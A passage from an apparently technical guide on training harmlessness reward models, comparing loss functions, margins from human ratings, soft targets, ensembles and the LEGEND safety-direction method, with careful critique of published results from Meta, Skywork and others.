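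Both responses in a pair go through the model in the same batch because the loss needs both scores. Meta used batches of 512 pairs, or 1,024 texts, and trained for one epoch, or a single pass over the data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose over the first 3% of the updates to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the others. It then fell gradually to a tenth of the peak.

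Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe a smaller run in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, for two passes over about 80,000 pairs from public datasets. The table compares their settings with Meta's and with the defaults in an April 2025 version of Hugging Face's trainer.

| Setting | Meta, Llama 2 | Liu and colleagues | Hugging Face defaults |
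|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pairs per batch | 512 | 128 | 8 per device |

The defaults use more passes over the data than either published run and a learning rate 5 to 50 times as high. They are probably general-purpose values that weren't chosen for large reward models, so a developer should override them. The trainer also drops examples longer than 1,024 tokens by default. This would remove few of Anthropic's harmlessness examples, which average about 150 tokens, but many of the longer conversations in Meta's data, where examples average about 800.

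Batch size should depend on the amount of data. A single pass over Anthropic's 43,966 harmlessness comparisons takes only 86 updates with Meta's batch size, and about 340 with batches of 128 pairs. Meta had far more data, so it still got enough updates with large batches. The smaller batch is a better starting point for someone who has only the public comparisons.

For InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shuffling these pairs into the dataset makes the reward model overfit, meaning that it memorises the training pairs instead of learning rules that carry over to new ones. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in a single pass through the data. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from one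 prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. This gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses it has, which also fixes the unequal weights in data like the PKU team's.

### Signs of overfitting

Meta made only one pass over the training data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. The textbook also describes a single pass as the most common practice. Liu and colleagues made two passes and still got good results on a public test, so one pass is a sensible default, but two can also work.

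The clearest sign of overfitting is that the loss keeps falling on the training pairs while it rises on held-out pairs. For reference, a judge that gives all responses the same score has a logistic loss of 0.69 without a margin, 1.31 with a margin of 1 and 3.05 with a margin of 3. Its hinge loss equals the margin. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair, even a perfect judge can't get the average logistic loss below 0.50 without a margin. A training loss far below the minimum set by annotator disagreement means the judge has memorised labels, including the wrong ones.

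Held-out loss can rise while pairwise accuracy stays the same if the judge grows more confident about pairs it ranks wrongly. Without a margin, a wrongly ranked pair has a logistic loss of 1.31 at Δ = −1 and 4.02 at Δ = −4, but it lowers accuracy by the same amount in both cases. Like the distortion from margins, this matters for RLHF but hardly matters for choosing the best of several responses.

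Losses from runs with different margins are not comparable. The judge that scores A at 1.50 and B at 0.70 has a loss of 0.37 under one margin and 2.31 under another. Pairwise accuracy on the same held-out pairs is a fairer comparison. Computing every judge's loss without a margin doesn't solve the problem, because that loss penalises the wider gaps that a margin is supposed to produce.

### Which loss makes the better judge

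Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight different losses. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which a reward model should score the better response higher. The table shows six of the eight losses.

| Loss | Average score | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no margin (Bradley–Terry) | 93.8 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
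| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 94.0 | 74.9 |

The temperature version divides the gap by a constant before applying the sigmoid. Focal loss puts even more weight on difficult pairs than the ordinary logistic loss does. Margin mean squared error is (Δ − m)², so it penalises gaps above the margin as well as below it. Cross-entropy trains the judge to score every chosen response high and every rejected one low, without comparing the two.

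Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain Bradley–Terry loss is best overall, which seems right for a general reward model. But the Safety column matters more for a harmlessness judge, and the order there is nearly reversed. Bradley–Terry scores 0.6 points below the hinge loss and 2.0 points below cross-entropy.

The hinge loss's lead is too small to rely on. When the researchers removed about 3,000 training pairs whose prompts might overlap with the test and retrained the Bradley–Terry model, its Safety score rose from 92.0 to 93.0. This small change in the data had a larger effect than switching to the hinge loss. A different margin m might also have raised or lowered the hinge loss's result.

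Cross-entropy's lead is harder to dismiss, and it has a plausible explanation. In the safety part of the training data, the researchers paired a refusal with an answer that complies. The refusal counts as better if the prompt is harmful, and the compliant answer does if the prompt is harmless. One can tell whether either response is right without seeing the other, so a loss that judges each response separately discards little useful information. In chat pairs, both responses may be good, and cross-entropy then trains the judge to give a good response a low score, which would fit the drop to 74.9. Harmlessness data with many pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses, like Meta's, would probably cause the same problem. The Safety score also mostly measures whether a judge prefers refusals in the right places, so it is a weaker measure of how well the judge ranks two harmful answers.

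None of the eight losses was the logistic form with a margin subtracted. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues tested that form in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), but on chatbots trained with DPO instead of separate reward models, and on general preference data. They could still measure pairwise accuracy because a DPO chatbot has an implied score for each response, based on how much more likely training has made it. On the full dataset, a fixed margin of 1 barely changed accuracy (71.18% with the margin, 71.15% without). When they trained on only 5,000 pairs, the margin lowered accuracy from 62.84% to 61.48%, a small drop but larger than the variation between repeated runs. Neither experiment showed a clear effect on RewardBench's safety pairs.

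The chatbots' answers improved slightly, however. In 54.9% of comparisons, a separate reward model preferred the answers of the chatbot trained with the fixed margin to those of the chatbot trained without it. A margin can thus improve a chatbot's answers without improving the reward model's ability to rank responses, which is the ability a harmlessness judge needs.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared subtracting a margin with multiplying the loss by it, using a margin for each pair based on how far apart the two responses had been rated. The two methods ranked held-out pairs about equally well on the full dataset, but the scaled loss did better on 5,000 pairs, at 64.0% against 61.3%. The researchers add that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), an earlier study of reward models, also found the scaled loss better. The scaled loss also has a theoretical advantage for a judge. If a pair has the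 same weight whichever response the annotator chooses, the strength of a preference changes how much the pair counts without distorting what the gap means, and an 80% majority still leads to a gap of 1.39.

Tang and colleagues, who also trained chatbots directly on preferences, found that the hinge loss, the logistic loss and several others performed about equally well once each had suitable settings. The best settings differed a lot between losses, so a comparison that tunes only one loss can easily favour it.

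*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most developers reduce strength ratings to a choice between two responses, and that Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because its benefits shrank as the models and data grew. A developer training a harmlessness judge should therefore start with the logistic loss and no margin, and add a margin only if it improves accuracy on held-out harmlessness pairs. A single fixed margin is the least promising kind, because it requires the same gap between the two scores whether response B encourages hurting the dog or merely has a worse tone than A.

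## Setting the margin from human ratings

A constant margin is the same for every pair, so it can't reflect how strong each preference is. The judge may still learn wider gaps for some pairs, because gaps add up across chains of comparisons, but this depends on which pairs the data contain.

Chittepu and colleagues found that a constant margin does little to make score gaps reflect the strength of preferences. Language models had scored every response in their training data, so the researchers could measure the strength of each preference by the difference in scores. Without a margin, the score gaps implied by their chatbots had a correlation of 0.294 with those differences. A constant margin of 1 left the correlation at 0.293, while setting each pair's margin to its score difference raised it to 0.343.

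### Margins from the strength rating

Meta's annotators had already rated how much better each chosen response was, so Touvron and colleagues could give each rating its own margin. They tried a schedule of small margins and one of large margins, both in the logistic form. The table shows how strongly each pair changes the weights when the current gap is 0.8, as it was for A and B partway through training.

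| Rating | Small margin | Size of slope | Large margin | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

At the same score gap, a "significantly better" pair produces a gradient almost three times as large as a "negligibly better" pair does under the large schedule, and less than twice as large under the small one.

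This approach gives the closest pairs no margin, which avoids the worst distortion of a constant margin. A pair with a 60% majority and a "negligibly better" rating keeps a gap of 0.41, whereas a constant margin of 3 would raise it to 2.32. A pair with a 95% majority and a "significantly better" rating gets a gap of 5.89, which is 14 times the weak one. Without a margin, the strong gap would be 7 times the weak one, so the large schedule exaggerates the difference between strong and weak preferences, while a constant margin of 3 flattens it to a ratio of 2.5.

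### What Llama 2's ablation found

Touvron and colleagues ran an ablation on the margin, comparing reward models trained with and without it. They measured pairwise accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
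| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin helps most on the clearest pairs, where small margins raise accuracy by 1.3 points and large ones by 1.6. Tripling the margins adds only 0.3 points on these pairs and lowers accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.7 points. One plausible reason is that the large schedule makes the clearest pairs influence training much more but leaves the influence of the closest pairs unchanged, so the closest pairs count for relatively less.

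These effects are small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 batches, so half a point on the average is at most 70 pairs. The ablation also doesn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs. The difference between the averages of 63.0% and 62.9% is meaningless. The rise on the clearest pairs is more believable, and Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on those pairs matters most for improving the chatbot.

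The best-known evidence for rating-based margins comes from Meta's helpfulness model. Meta published no margin ablation for its safety model, so this evidence doesn't cover harmlessness. Meta's safety ablation instead tested an added loss term that uses the safe and unsafe labels.

A margin also has less room to improve the safety model. Meta's final safety judge ranked 94.3% of the "significantly better" safety pairs correctly. In the helpfulness ablation, the large margins removed about 8% of the errors on pairs with this rating, and the same proportional reduction here would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The safety judge was much less accurate on pairs rated "better" (76.3%), "slightly better" (65.7%) and "negligibly better" (55.3%), but the margin made little difference to accuracy on such pairs in the helpfulness model.

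### Scores in two clusters

When Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores of the test responses, they noticed that the margin had a side effect. It moved the scores towards the extremes and split them into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. This is roughly what one would expect, because a response with a middling score is too close to both ends of the range to satisfy a margin of 3, so training moves it up if annotators chose it and down if they rejected it.

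The loss separates winners from losers, and a winner can be unsafe, so the two clusters may not give a harmlessness judge a reliable line between safe and unsafe responses. Suppose annotators rate B significantly better than a response with detailed instructions for hurting the dog. With a margin of 3, training raises B's score to widen the gap, which may move B closer to A. Both responses are unsafe in 35% of Meta's safety pairs, so this would happen often.

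The split can also cause problems in RLHF. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and they suggest work on calibrating the scores.

### A case where the margin lowered accuracy

In *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*, Thorne, Robinson and colleagues (2024) wanted hard reading-comprehension questions for testing the search tools of museums and archives. They trained a reward model to tell which of two questions about a text is harder. Three question-answering models attempted each question, and its difficulty was the number of models that failed, from 0 to 3. They used the same loss as Llama 2, but the margin was the difference in difficulty between the two questions, so it came from the models' results instead of human ratings.

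The margin slightly lowered accuracy, from 70.69% to 70.38% when the reward model could read the source text and from 63.66% to 62.39% when it couldn't. These drops amount to about 3 and 12 of the 950 held-out pairs. The margin didn't help the question generator either, which produced slightly easier questions when trained on the margin model's scores than when trained without the margin.

Thorne and colleagues suggest that the signs of difficulty are subtle, and that the higher losses from the margin led to adjustments that were too large. This fits the larger drop without the source text, since the model then had little evidence for the wide gaps the loss required. The margins were also crude, because a lucky answer from one of the three models changes the margin by a full point.

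The same could happen with harmlessness data. When two safe answers differ only in tone or care, the signs of which one annotators will prefer are also subtle. This is a good reason to keep the margin near zero for weak ratings.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Strength ratings have the same weakness as grades, because annotators don't share a scale. Two people can agree that A beats B, but one may call A "significantly better" and the other just "better". Chittepu and colleagues propose replacing the rating with another comparison, in which the annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. For example, an annotator might judge that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for A over the answer that recommends shouting at the dog.

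The score gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − clip(Δ_weak, 0, 10))

Suppose the judge has a gap of 0.8 between A and B, the stronger pair, and 0.5 between A and the shouting answer, the weaker pair. The weaker pair's gap is the margin, so the loss on the stronger pair is 0.55. If training on other pairs widens the weaker pair's gap to 1.2, that loss rises to 0.91, and the stronger pair's gap has to grow as well to bring it back down.

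Training treats the weaker gap as a constant. Otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking that gap or reversing the order of the weaker pair. The clipping function keeps the margin between 0 and 10. A weaker pair that the model ranks wrongly has a negative gap, so it imposes no margin. Without these limits, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. For further stability, a slowly updated copy of the model computes the margins.

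The two preferences may concern different prompts, so an annotator could compare the dog pair with a pair about medical advice. Unlike ordinary comparisons, this puts the score gaps for different prompts on a common scale. The scores themselves still aren't on a common scale, because the loss uses only the gaps.

Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random sampling draws two preferences at random and trains on the stronger one, so strong preferences come up more often. Iterative sampling pairs every preference with two weaker ones, so all preferences count about equally. The table shows the results for chatbots with 3 billion parameters, including how often a separate reward model preferred their answers to those of the chatbot trained without a margin.

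| Use of preference strength | Pairwise accuracy | Answers preferred | RewardBench Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.15% | – | 71.5 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.18% | 54.9% | 71.2 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85% | 61.3% | 75.7 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.05% | 53.7% | 75.5 |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.09% | 62.4% | 81.9 |
| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 79.97% | 57.8% | 81.3 |

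Iterative sampling has by far the highest accuracy, but random sampling produces better answers. This is because the iterative version ranks more of the weak pairs correctly but fewer of the strong ones. Weak pairs are often noisy, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect that fitting them makes the chatbot worse. Favoring weak pairs over strong ones would be bad for a harmlessness judge, because confusing two very different answers is much more serious than confusing two that differ slightly in bluntness, although both count as one error in the average.

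There is another reason to be suspicious of the 80%. When the researchers flipped some of the strength labels at random, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, even with half of the labels flipped. A label that is wrong half the time carries no information, so knowing which preference is stronger can't be the main source of the accuracy gain. (The correlation with true preference strength did fall as the noise increased, so the labels do seem to teach the model something about strength.)

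The gain of about 10 points on RewardBench's safety pairs is more relevant to a harmlessness judge. A model with 8 billion parameters also improved, with its Safety score rising from 57.0 without a margin to 68.5 with random sampling and 72.0 with iterative sampling. But in these experiments, the researchers inferred which preference was stronger from the scores in the dataset. When GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels for 5,000 pairs, the Safety score was 62.5, slightly below the 64.1 without a margin. The answers still improved, with the separate reward model preferring them 62.2% of the time.

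None of these experiments used human strength comparisons, harmlessness data or a separately trained reward model. The method is also demanding for annotators, who have to read up to two prompts and four responses for each label. It is worth a small trial if annotators' strength ratings are inconsistent, but there isn't enough evidence to make it the default.

### Using strength as a weight

A developer can also use the rating to weight each pair, as in the scaled loss, −m · log σ(Δ). When two pairs push the model in opposite directions, the one with the stronger rated preference then has more influence.

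*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared three losses for training reward models with human ratings of preference strength. On RewardBench, the plain Bradley–Terry loss and the loss with a margin both averaged 91.5, and the scaled loss averaged 92.7. The scaled loss also beat the plain one, 93.7 to 92.7, when training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss because of this result, so its choice is not independent evidence for that loss.

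Both models averaged 91.5, but with the margin, the Safety score rose from 90.5 to 94.6 and Reasoning fell from 97.9 to 94.8. This is the closest thing to a test of rating-based margins on harmlessness, and the margin did better than the plain loss. However, the two models had different learning rates, and RewardBench's safety pairs mainly test whether a judge prefers refusals when they are appropriate.

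Weights can also change what the judge learns from disagreement. Suppose 80% of annotators find one response slightly better (weight 1), and the other 20% find it significantly worse (weight 3). The weighted votes are 0.8 against 0.6, so the gap settles at log(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29 instead of 1.39, and the predicted preference drops from 80% to 57%. This may be desirable if the minority noticed a serious danger that the others missed, but less so if some annotators call everything "significantly better".

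Removing close pairs has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses and trained the Llama 3 reward model without a margin. Annotators also edited some chosen responses to improve them, and Meta ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. This ranking gives some information about the strength of preferences without separate ratings, because the gap between the edited and rejected responses combines the other two gaps.

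### Using strength as a soft target

The Bradley–Terry loss treats every label as certain, as if everyone would prefer the chosen response. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace this certainty with a probability that depends on the strength of the preference:

p = σ(γ · m)

loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

Here m is the strength and γ is a scaling factor that the developer tunes on held-out data. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, that is, when Δ = γ · m. With γ = 1 and Llama 2's large schedule, the targets for the four ratings are 95%, 88%, 73% and 50%, and the gaps settle at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Unlike a margin in the logistic form, a soft target also limits the gap when annotators all agree. For example, a target of 95% pulls a gap of 5 back towards 3.

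With this method, a strength of 0 gives a target of 50%, so the judge learns to score the two responses equally and the annotator's choice has no effect. A developer who thinks that "negligibly better" still means something should assign that rating a small positive strength.

Kim and colleagues trained reward models on the same general dataset that Chittepu and colleagues used. Soft targets raised the RewardBench Safety score from 51.1 to 55.6 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 74.4 to 77.8 for one with 7 billion. When Kim and colleagues trained the larger model with DPO instead, soft targets lowered its Safety score from 73.7 to 71.1. However, on older preference datasets, including Anthropic's, soft targets reduced the average difference between that model's confidence and its accuracy from 20 percentage points to 10.

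The gain seems to depend on giving each pair its own target. Label smoothing, which lowers every target by the same amount, reduced a chatbot's score on a 10-point benchmark from 7.40 to 7.12, whereas targets based on preference strength raised it to 7.53. Dropping close pairs also made the chatbot worse on this dataset. Dropping them helped on noisier data based on Reddit votes, but soft targets helped more.

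*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft targets did not help its reward model separate similar responses, while a margin helped slightly. The paper used a model to compute preference strength.

All these methods require someone to turn words such as "slightly better" into numbers, but the step from "slightly better" to "better" may differ in size from the next one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem with ordinal regression, which treats the ratings as ordered categories and uses the score gap to predict which one the annotator picks. Training can then fit the boundaries between categories to the data, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

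### Choosing a schedule

None of these studies tested a rating-based margin on a judge trained for harmlessness, so developers have to run the comparison on their own data. They should group the held-out pairs by preference strength, because average accuracy depends on the share of close pairs in the test set. That share rose from week to week in Meta's data, which would lower the average even if the judge stayed the same.

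1. Set aside harmlessness pairs with strength ratings, and keep their prompts out of the training data. Each rating needs at least 1,000 pairs, and preferably several thousand.
2. Train a judge without a margin, one with small margins and one with large margins. If there is enough compute, add one that uses the ratings as weights and one that uses them as soft targets. Tune the learning rate separately for each, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
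3. Compare accuracy within each rating. Before looking at the results, decide how much accuracy on close pairs is worth giving up for a gain on the clearest ones. For a harmlessness judge, it makes sense to give the clearest pairs priority, especially those with one safe and one unsafe response.
4. Check whether the differences are larger than the noise. If two judges disagree on 5% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.7 points. A gain of 1.6 points, like Meta's on its clearest pairs, would then only just stand out, and a gain of half a point would not.
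5. Plot the scores. If they split into two clusters and the judge will be used for RLHF, choose smaller margins, weights or soft targets, even if large margins are slightly more accurate.

If no schedule clearly beats the judge trained without a margin, the developer should leave the margin out. Anthropic's and the PKU team's public pairs have no strength ratings. Developers who have only these pairs can pay annotators to rate a few thousand held-out pairs, which is enough to compare finished judges, but a rating-based margin needs a rating for every training pair.

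## Setting the margin automatically

Most public harmlessness data have no strength ratings, and adding them is expensive. In *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), three people rated 200 pairs on a three-step scale, which took about four hours and cost about $40 per person. At that rate, rating Anthropic's 43,966 harmlessness comparisons would take each of the three about 880 hours and cost about $26,000 in total.

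Several research groups have therefore tried to compute the margin instead. They all use the logistic form, so their results don't cover the hinge form.

One way to set the margin automatically is to have a language model rate how much better one response is than the other. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-step scale like Meta's. With margins from these ratings, their reward model ranked 61.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 60.8% without a margin. But GPT-4 seems to be a poor judge of how much safer one response is than another. It gave the top rating, "distinctly superior", to 91 of 100 harmlessness pairs, while Feng and colleagues' human raters gave that rating to 24. When most pairs get the same rating, the margin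 is nearly constant.

### Averaging several reward models

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* takes the margin from other reward models. The researchers trained ten of them on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, changing only the order of the pairs, and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair:

m = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that supplies one. The average gap is 9.16. In another, the two responses ask nearly the same question about the user's running plans, and the average gap is 0.003. In a third, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap is −5.86, which means the models on average scored the advice higher.

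These averages track the quality of the labels well. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

About a quarter of the training pairs have a negative average, which makes the margin negative too. If the new judge gives both answers about studying the same score, the slope of the loss is 0.003 instead of the usual 0.5, so training almost ignores the label. Unless the developer sets negative margins to zero, the method therefore also works as a filter for suspicious labels. (The paper's printed loss subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on the weights. This is presumably a misprint, and developers should subtract the margin from the gap.)

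There is a theoretical reason not to expect much more from it. Suppose the ensemble has learned the gap of 1.39 that matches an 80% majority for response A. The margin is then 1.39 on the labels that favour A. On the labels that favour B, the chosen and rejected responses trade places, so the margin is −1.39. The average loss is

0.8 · log(1 + e^(1.39 − Δ)) + 0.2 · log(1 + e^(Δ − 1.39))

which is lowest at Δ = 1.39 + log 4 ≈ 2.77, exactly twice the ensemble's gap. The same calculation works for any majority. In the ideal case, the new judge ends up with the ensemble's scores multiplied by two, and its ranking doesn't change at all. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the ways in which real training falls short of this ideal, for example because averaging ten models cancels some of their individual errors.

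The results on harmful prompts fit this. The researchers trained chatbots on the different judges and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The chatbot trained with the margin judge won 22% of the comparisons against the one trained without a margin, lost 6%, and tied 72%. When the researchers instead used the ensemble to flip suspicious labels, without a margin, the resulting chatbot won 66% and lost 10%. An ensemble seems to be much more useful for finding wrong labels than for setting margins.

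### The judge's own score gaps

An ensemble requires training several models before the real one. Qin and colleagues avoid this by using the scores of the judge that is in training. They compute the average gap in each batch, and use it as the margin for the pairs that fall short of it:

m = average gap of the batch, if Δ is below that average

m = 0, otherwise

Suppose a batch has four pairs with gaps of −2.0, 0.8, 1.4 and 5.8, so the average is 1.5.

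| Gap | Margin | Size of slope without margin | Size of slope with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 5.8 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The margin most affects pairs that the judge already ranks correctly but with a smaller gap than average. It hardly changes the loss on the wrongly ranked pair, where the slope was already close to the maximum. This is fortunate, because many pairs with very negative gaps are mislabeled.

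The rule gives a pair just below the average gap a slope of about 0.50 and a pair just above it a slope of about 0.18, although their gaps are almost identical. The average also rises as training widens the gaps, so the margin keeps changing. Developers who try the method should treat the average as a constant when they compute gradients, as Chittepu and colleagues do with their margins.

Qin and colleagues tested five models on six preference datasets, and accuracy rose in all thirty cases. This consistency suggests that the effect is real, though mostly small. On Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the four larger models gained between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, went from 58.9% to 65.2%. But it started about ten points below a model with 1.1 billion parameters, so its gain may reflect a weak baseline more than the benefit of the margin.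 The study doesn't measure harmlessness separately from helpfulness.

### LEGEND's safety direction

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test on harmlessness data. Their method, LEGEND, uses a language model's internal representations to estimate how much safer one response is than another. It relies on the finding that language models often represent a property such as safety as a direction, so that shifting a text's representation along it makes the model treat the text as safer. The method has four steps.

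1. A language model writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each of about 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Feng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which they had taught to follow instructions but not to refuse. The harmless answers come from a template such as "I cannot answer that".
2. The model reads each request with each answer, and the developer takes the embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes for the last token. Subtracting the harmful answer's embedding from the harmless one's and averaging over all requests gives a vector v. Dividing v by its length gives the safety direction s.
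3. For each preference pair, the developer subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and takes the dot product with s. This number measures how far apart the responses are in the direction of safety.
4. The developer sorts these numbers into ten bins of equal size. Pairs in the lowest bin get a margin of 0.1, pairs in the next one 0.2, and so on up to 1.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Say the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). If A's embedding minus B's is (2, 1), the dot product is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.0. If A's embedding minus that of the answer that recommends shouting at the dog is (2, −1), the dot product is 0.4. The two differences have the same length, but the one between A and B aligns more closely with the safety direction, so that pair gets a larger margin.

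The resulting margins cover about the same range as Meta's small schedule. (The examples that Feng and colleagues print from their released data have margins of 0.0, 0.4 and 0.9, so the released scale may start at 0.)

The weak point is the choice of harmless answers. They are all refusals, so the direction may measure how much a response sounds like a refusal, in which case it could underrate Response A, which is harmless but doesn't refuse. The requests also differ from those in the preference data. Malware and security account for 34% of AdvBench but only 1% of Anthropic's pairs, while prejudice and offensive language account for 3% of AdvBench and 32% of Anthropic's pairs. Feng and colleagues take the method's success despite this mismatch as a sign that it generalises.

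### What LEGEND gained

Feng and colleagues trained reward models on 12,254 of Anthropic's single-turn harmlessness pairs and on 9,000 PKU pairs. For comparison, they computed margins with one, two and three reward models, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* did. The main text gives results for four models, and an appendix gives results for all seven. The table shows the average gain in pairwise accuracy, in percentage points, over the same models trained without a margin.

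| Source of the margin | Anthropic, 4 models | PKU, 4 models | Anthropic, 7 models | PKU, 7 models | Minutes to label Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.81 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 25–92 |
| Three reward models | 1.89 | 2.62 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 75–276 |
| LEGEND | 2.05 | 2.34 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 23 |

LEGEND labels the pairs 3 to 12 times faster than an ensemble of three reward models, depending on their size, because it needs no training once the annotating model is ready. However, over all seven models, the ensemble improves accuracy slightly more on both datasets.

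The gains are small compared with the uncertainty in each measurement. The Anthropic test set used here has 662 pairs, so an accuracy near 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. The interval for the difference between two judges is narrower because both score the same pairs. If they disagree on 10% of the pairs, it is about ±2.4 points, which is more than the average gain of 2.05 points (14 pairs). Only the smallest model's gain of 3.65 points would clearly exceed that margin.

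Feng and colleagues address this problem by testing across models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the gains are more consistently positive than expected by chance. They found a significant difference on both datasets. With four models the test can't reach significance, because even if the margin did nothing, all four gains would have the same sign 12.5% of the time (2 out of 16 cases). With seven models the figure is 1.6% (2 out of 128), and LEGEND raised the accuracy of all seven on both datasets.

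This is decent evidence that something improved, but it is weaker than the 1.6% suggests, because the seven models share the same margins and test pairs. If those 662 pairs happen to suit LEGEND's margins, all seven models benefit, so they don't count as seven independent experiments.

### What the ablations suggest

Feng and colleagues also varied the method itself. The table gives the average gains of the same four models.

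| Version of LEGEND | Anthropic | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bins | 2.05 | 2.34 |
| 7 bins | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| 5 bins | 1.30 | 1.99 |
| 3 bins | 0.07 | 1.69 |
| No bins | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| No safety direction | 0.67 | −1.04 |
| 10 bins, larger annotating model | 1.36 | −0.11 |

Replacing the projection with the raw difference between embeddings lowers the gain on both datasets, so the safety direction probably contributes something. The results are too erratic to support Feng and colleagues' argument that binning helps because it removes noise from the margins, and that small reward models do better with few bins and large ones with many. On the PKU data, the model with 2.8 billion parameters reached 58.2% with seven bins and 63.5% with ten. The smallest model did better with three bins than with ten on the PKU data, but worse on Anthropic's.

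Changing from seven bins to ten moves most margins only slightly, so swings of five points look like training noise. Ten bins also gave the highest average on both datasets, and the main results use ten bins and the same test pairs. If the ablation influenced that choice, the headline gains are overstated. The average gain across all four bin counts, 1.2 points on Anthropic's data and 1.5 on the PKU data, is probably a better estimate.

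The larger annotating model's result is surprising, because a stronger model should recognise harm at least as well. Feng and colleagues note that its projections cluster more tightly and suggest choosing an annotating model whose projections spread out more. But equal-sized bins use only the order of the projections, so tighter clustering can't change the margins directly. It could make the order noisier, but the two models' orders are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 on the PKU data. It is unclear why such similar margins would lead to a gain of 2.34 points with one model and a small loss with the other.

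The comparison with the ensemble raises a more serious doubt about whether it matters which pairs get large margins. On the PKU data, LEGEND's margins have a rank correlation of −0.08 with those of the three reward models, so the two methods barely agree on which pairs deserve a large margin. Yet both raise accuracy by about two points. Each may capture a different part of what makes a preference strong, but a simpler explanation is that the gain comes mostly from having a margin at all. The experiments can't rule this out because they include neither a constant margin nor LEGEND's margins shuffled among the pairs.

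The best evidence for LEGEND's margins is their agreement with human ratings. On 100 of Anthropic's pairs, LEGEND gave the same rating as the human majority on a three-step scale 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the ensemble of three reward models. Given how often each rating occurs, chance alone would produce about 34%. On the PKU data, LEGEND matched 46% of the time, with about 37% expected by chance. So LEGEND does slightly better than chance, and the ensemble does slightly worse. However, rating every pair "negligibly better" would have matched the human raters more often than LEGEND did, at 50% on Anthropic's pairs and 59% on the PKU pairs. The raters were instructed to consider relevance, clarity, completeness and tone as well as harm.

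### Harmless but irrelevant answers

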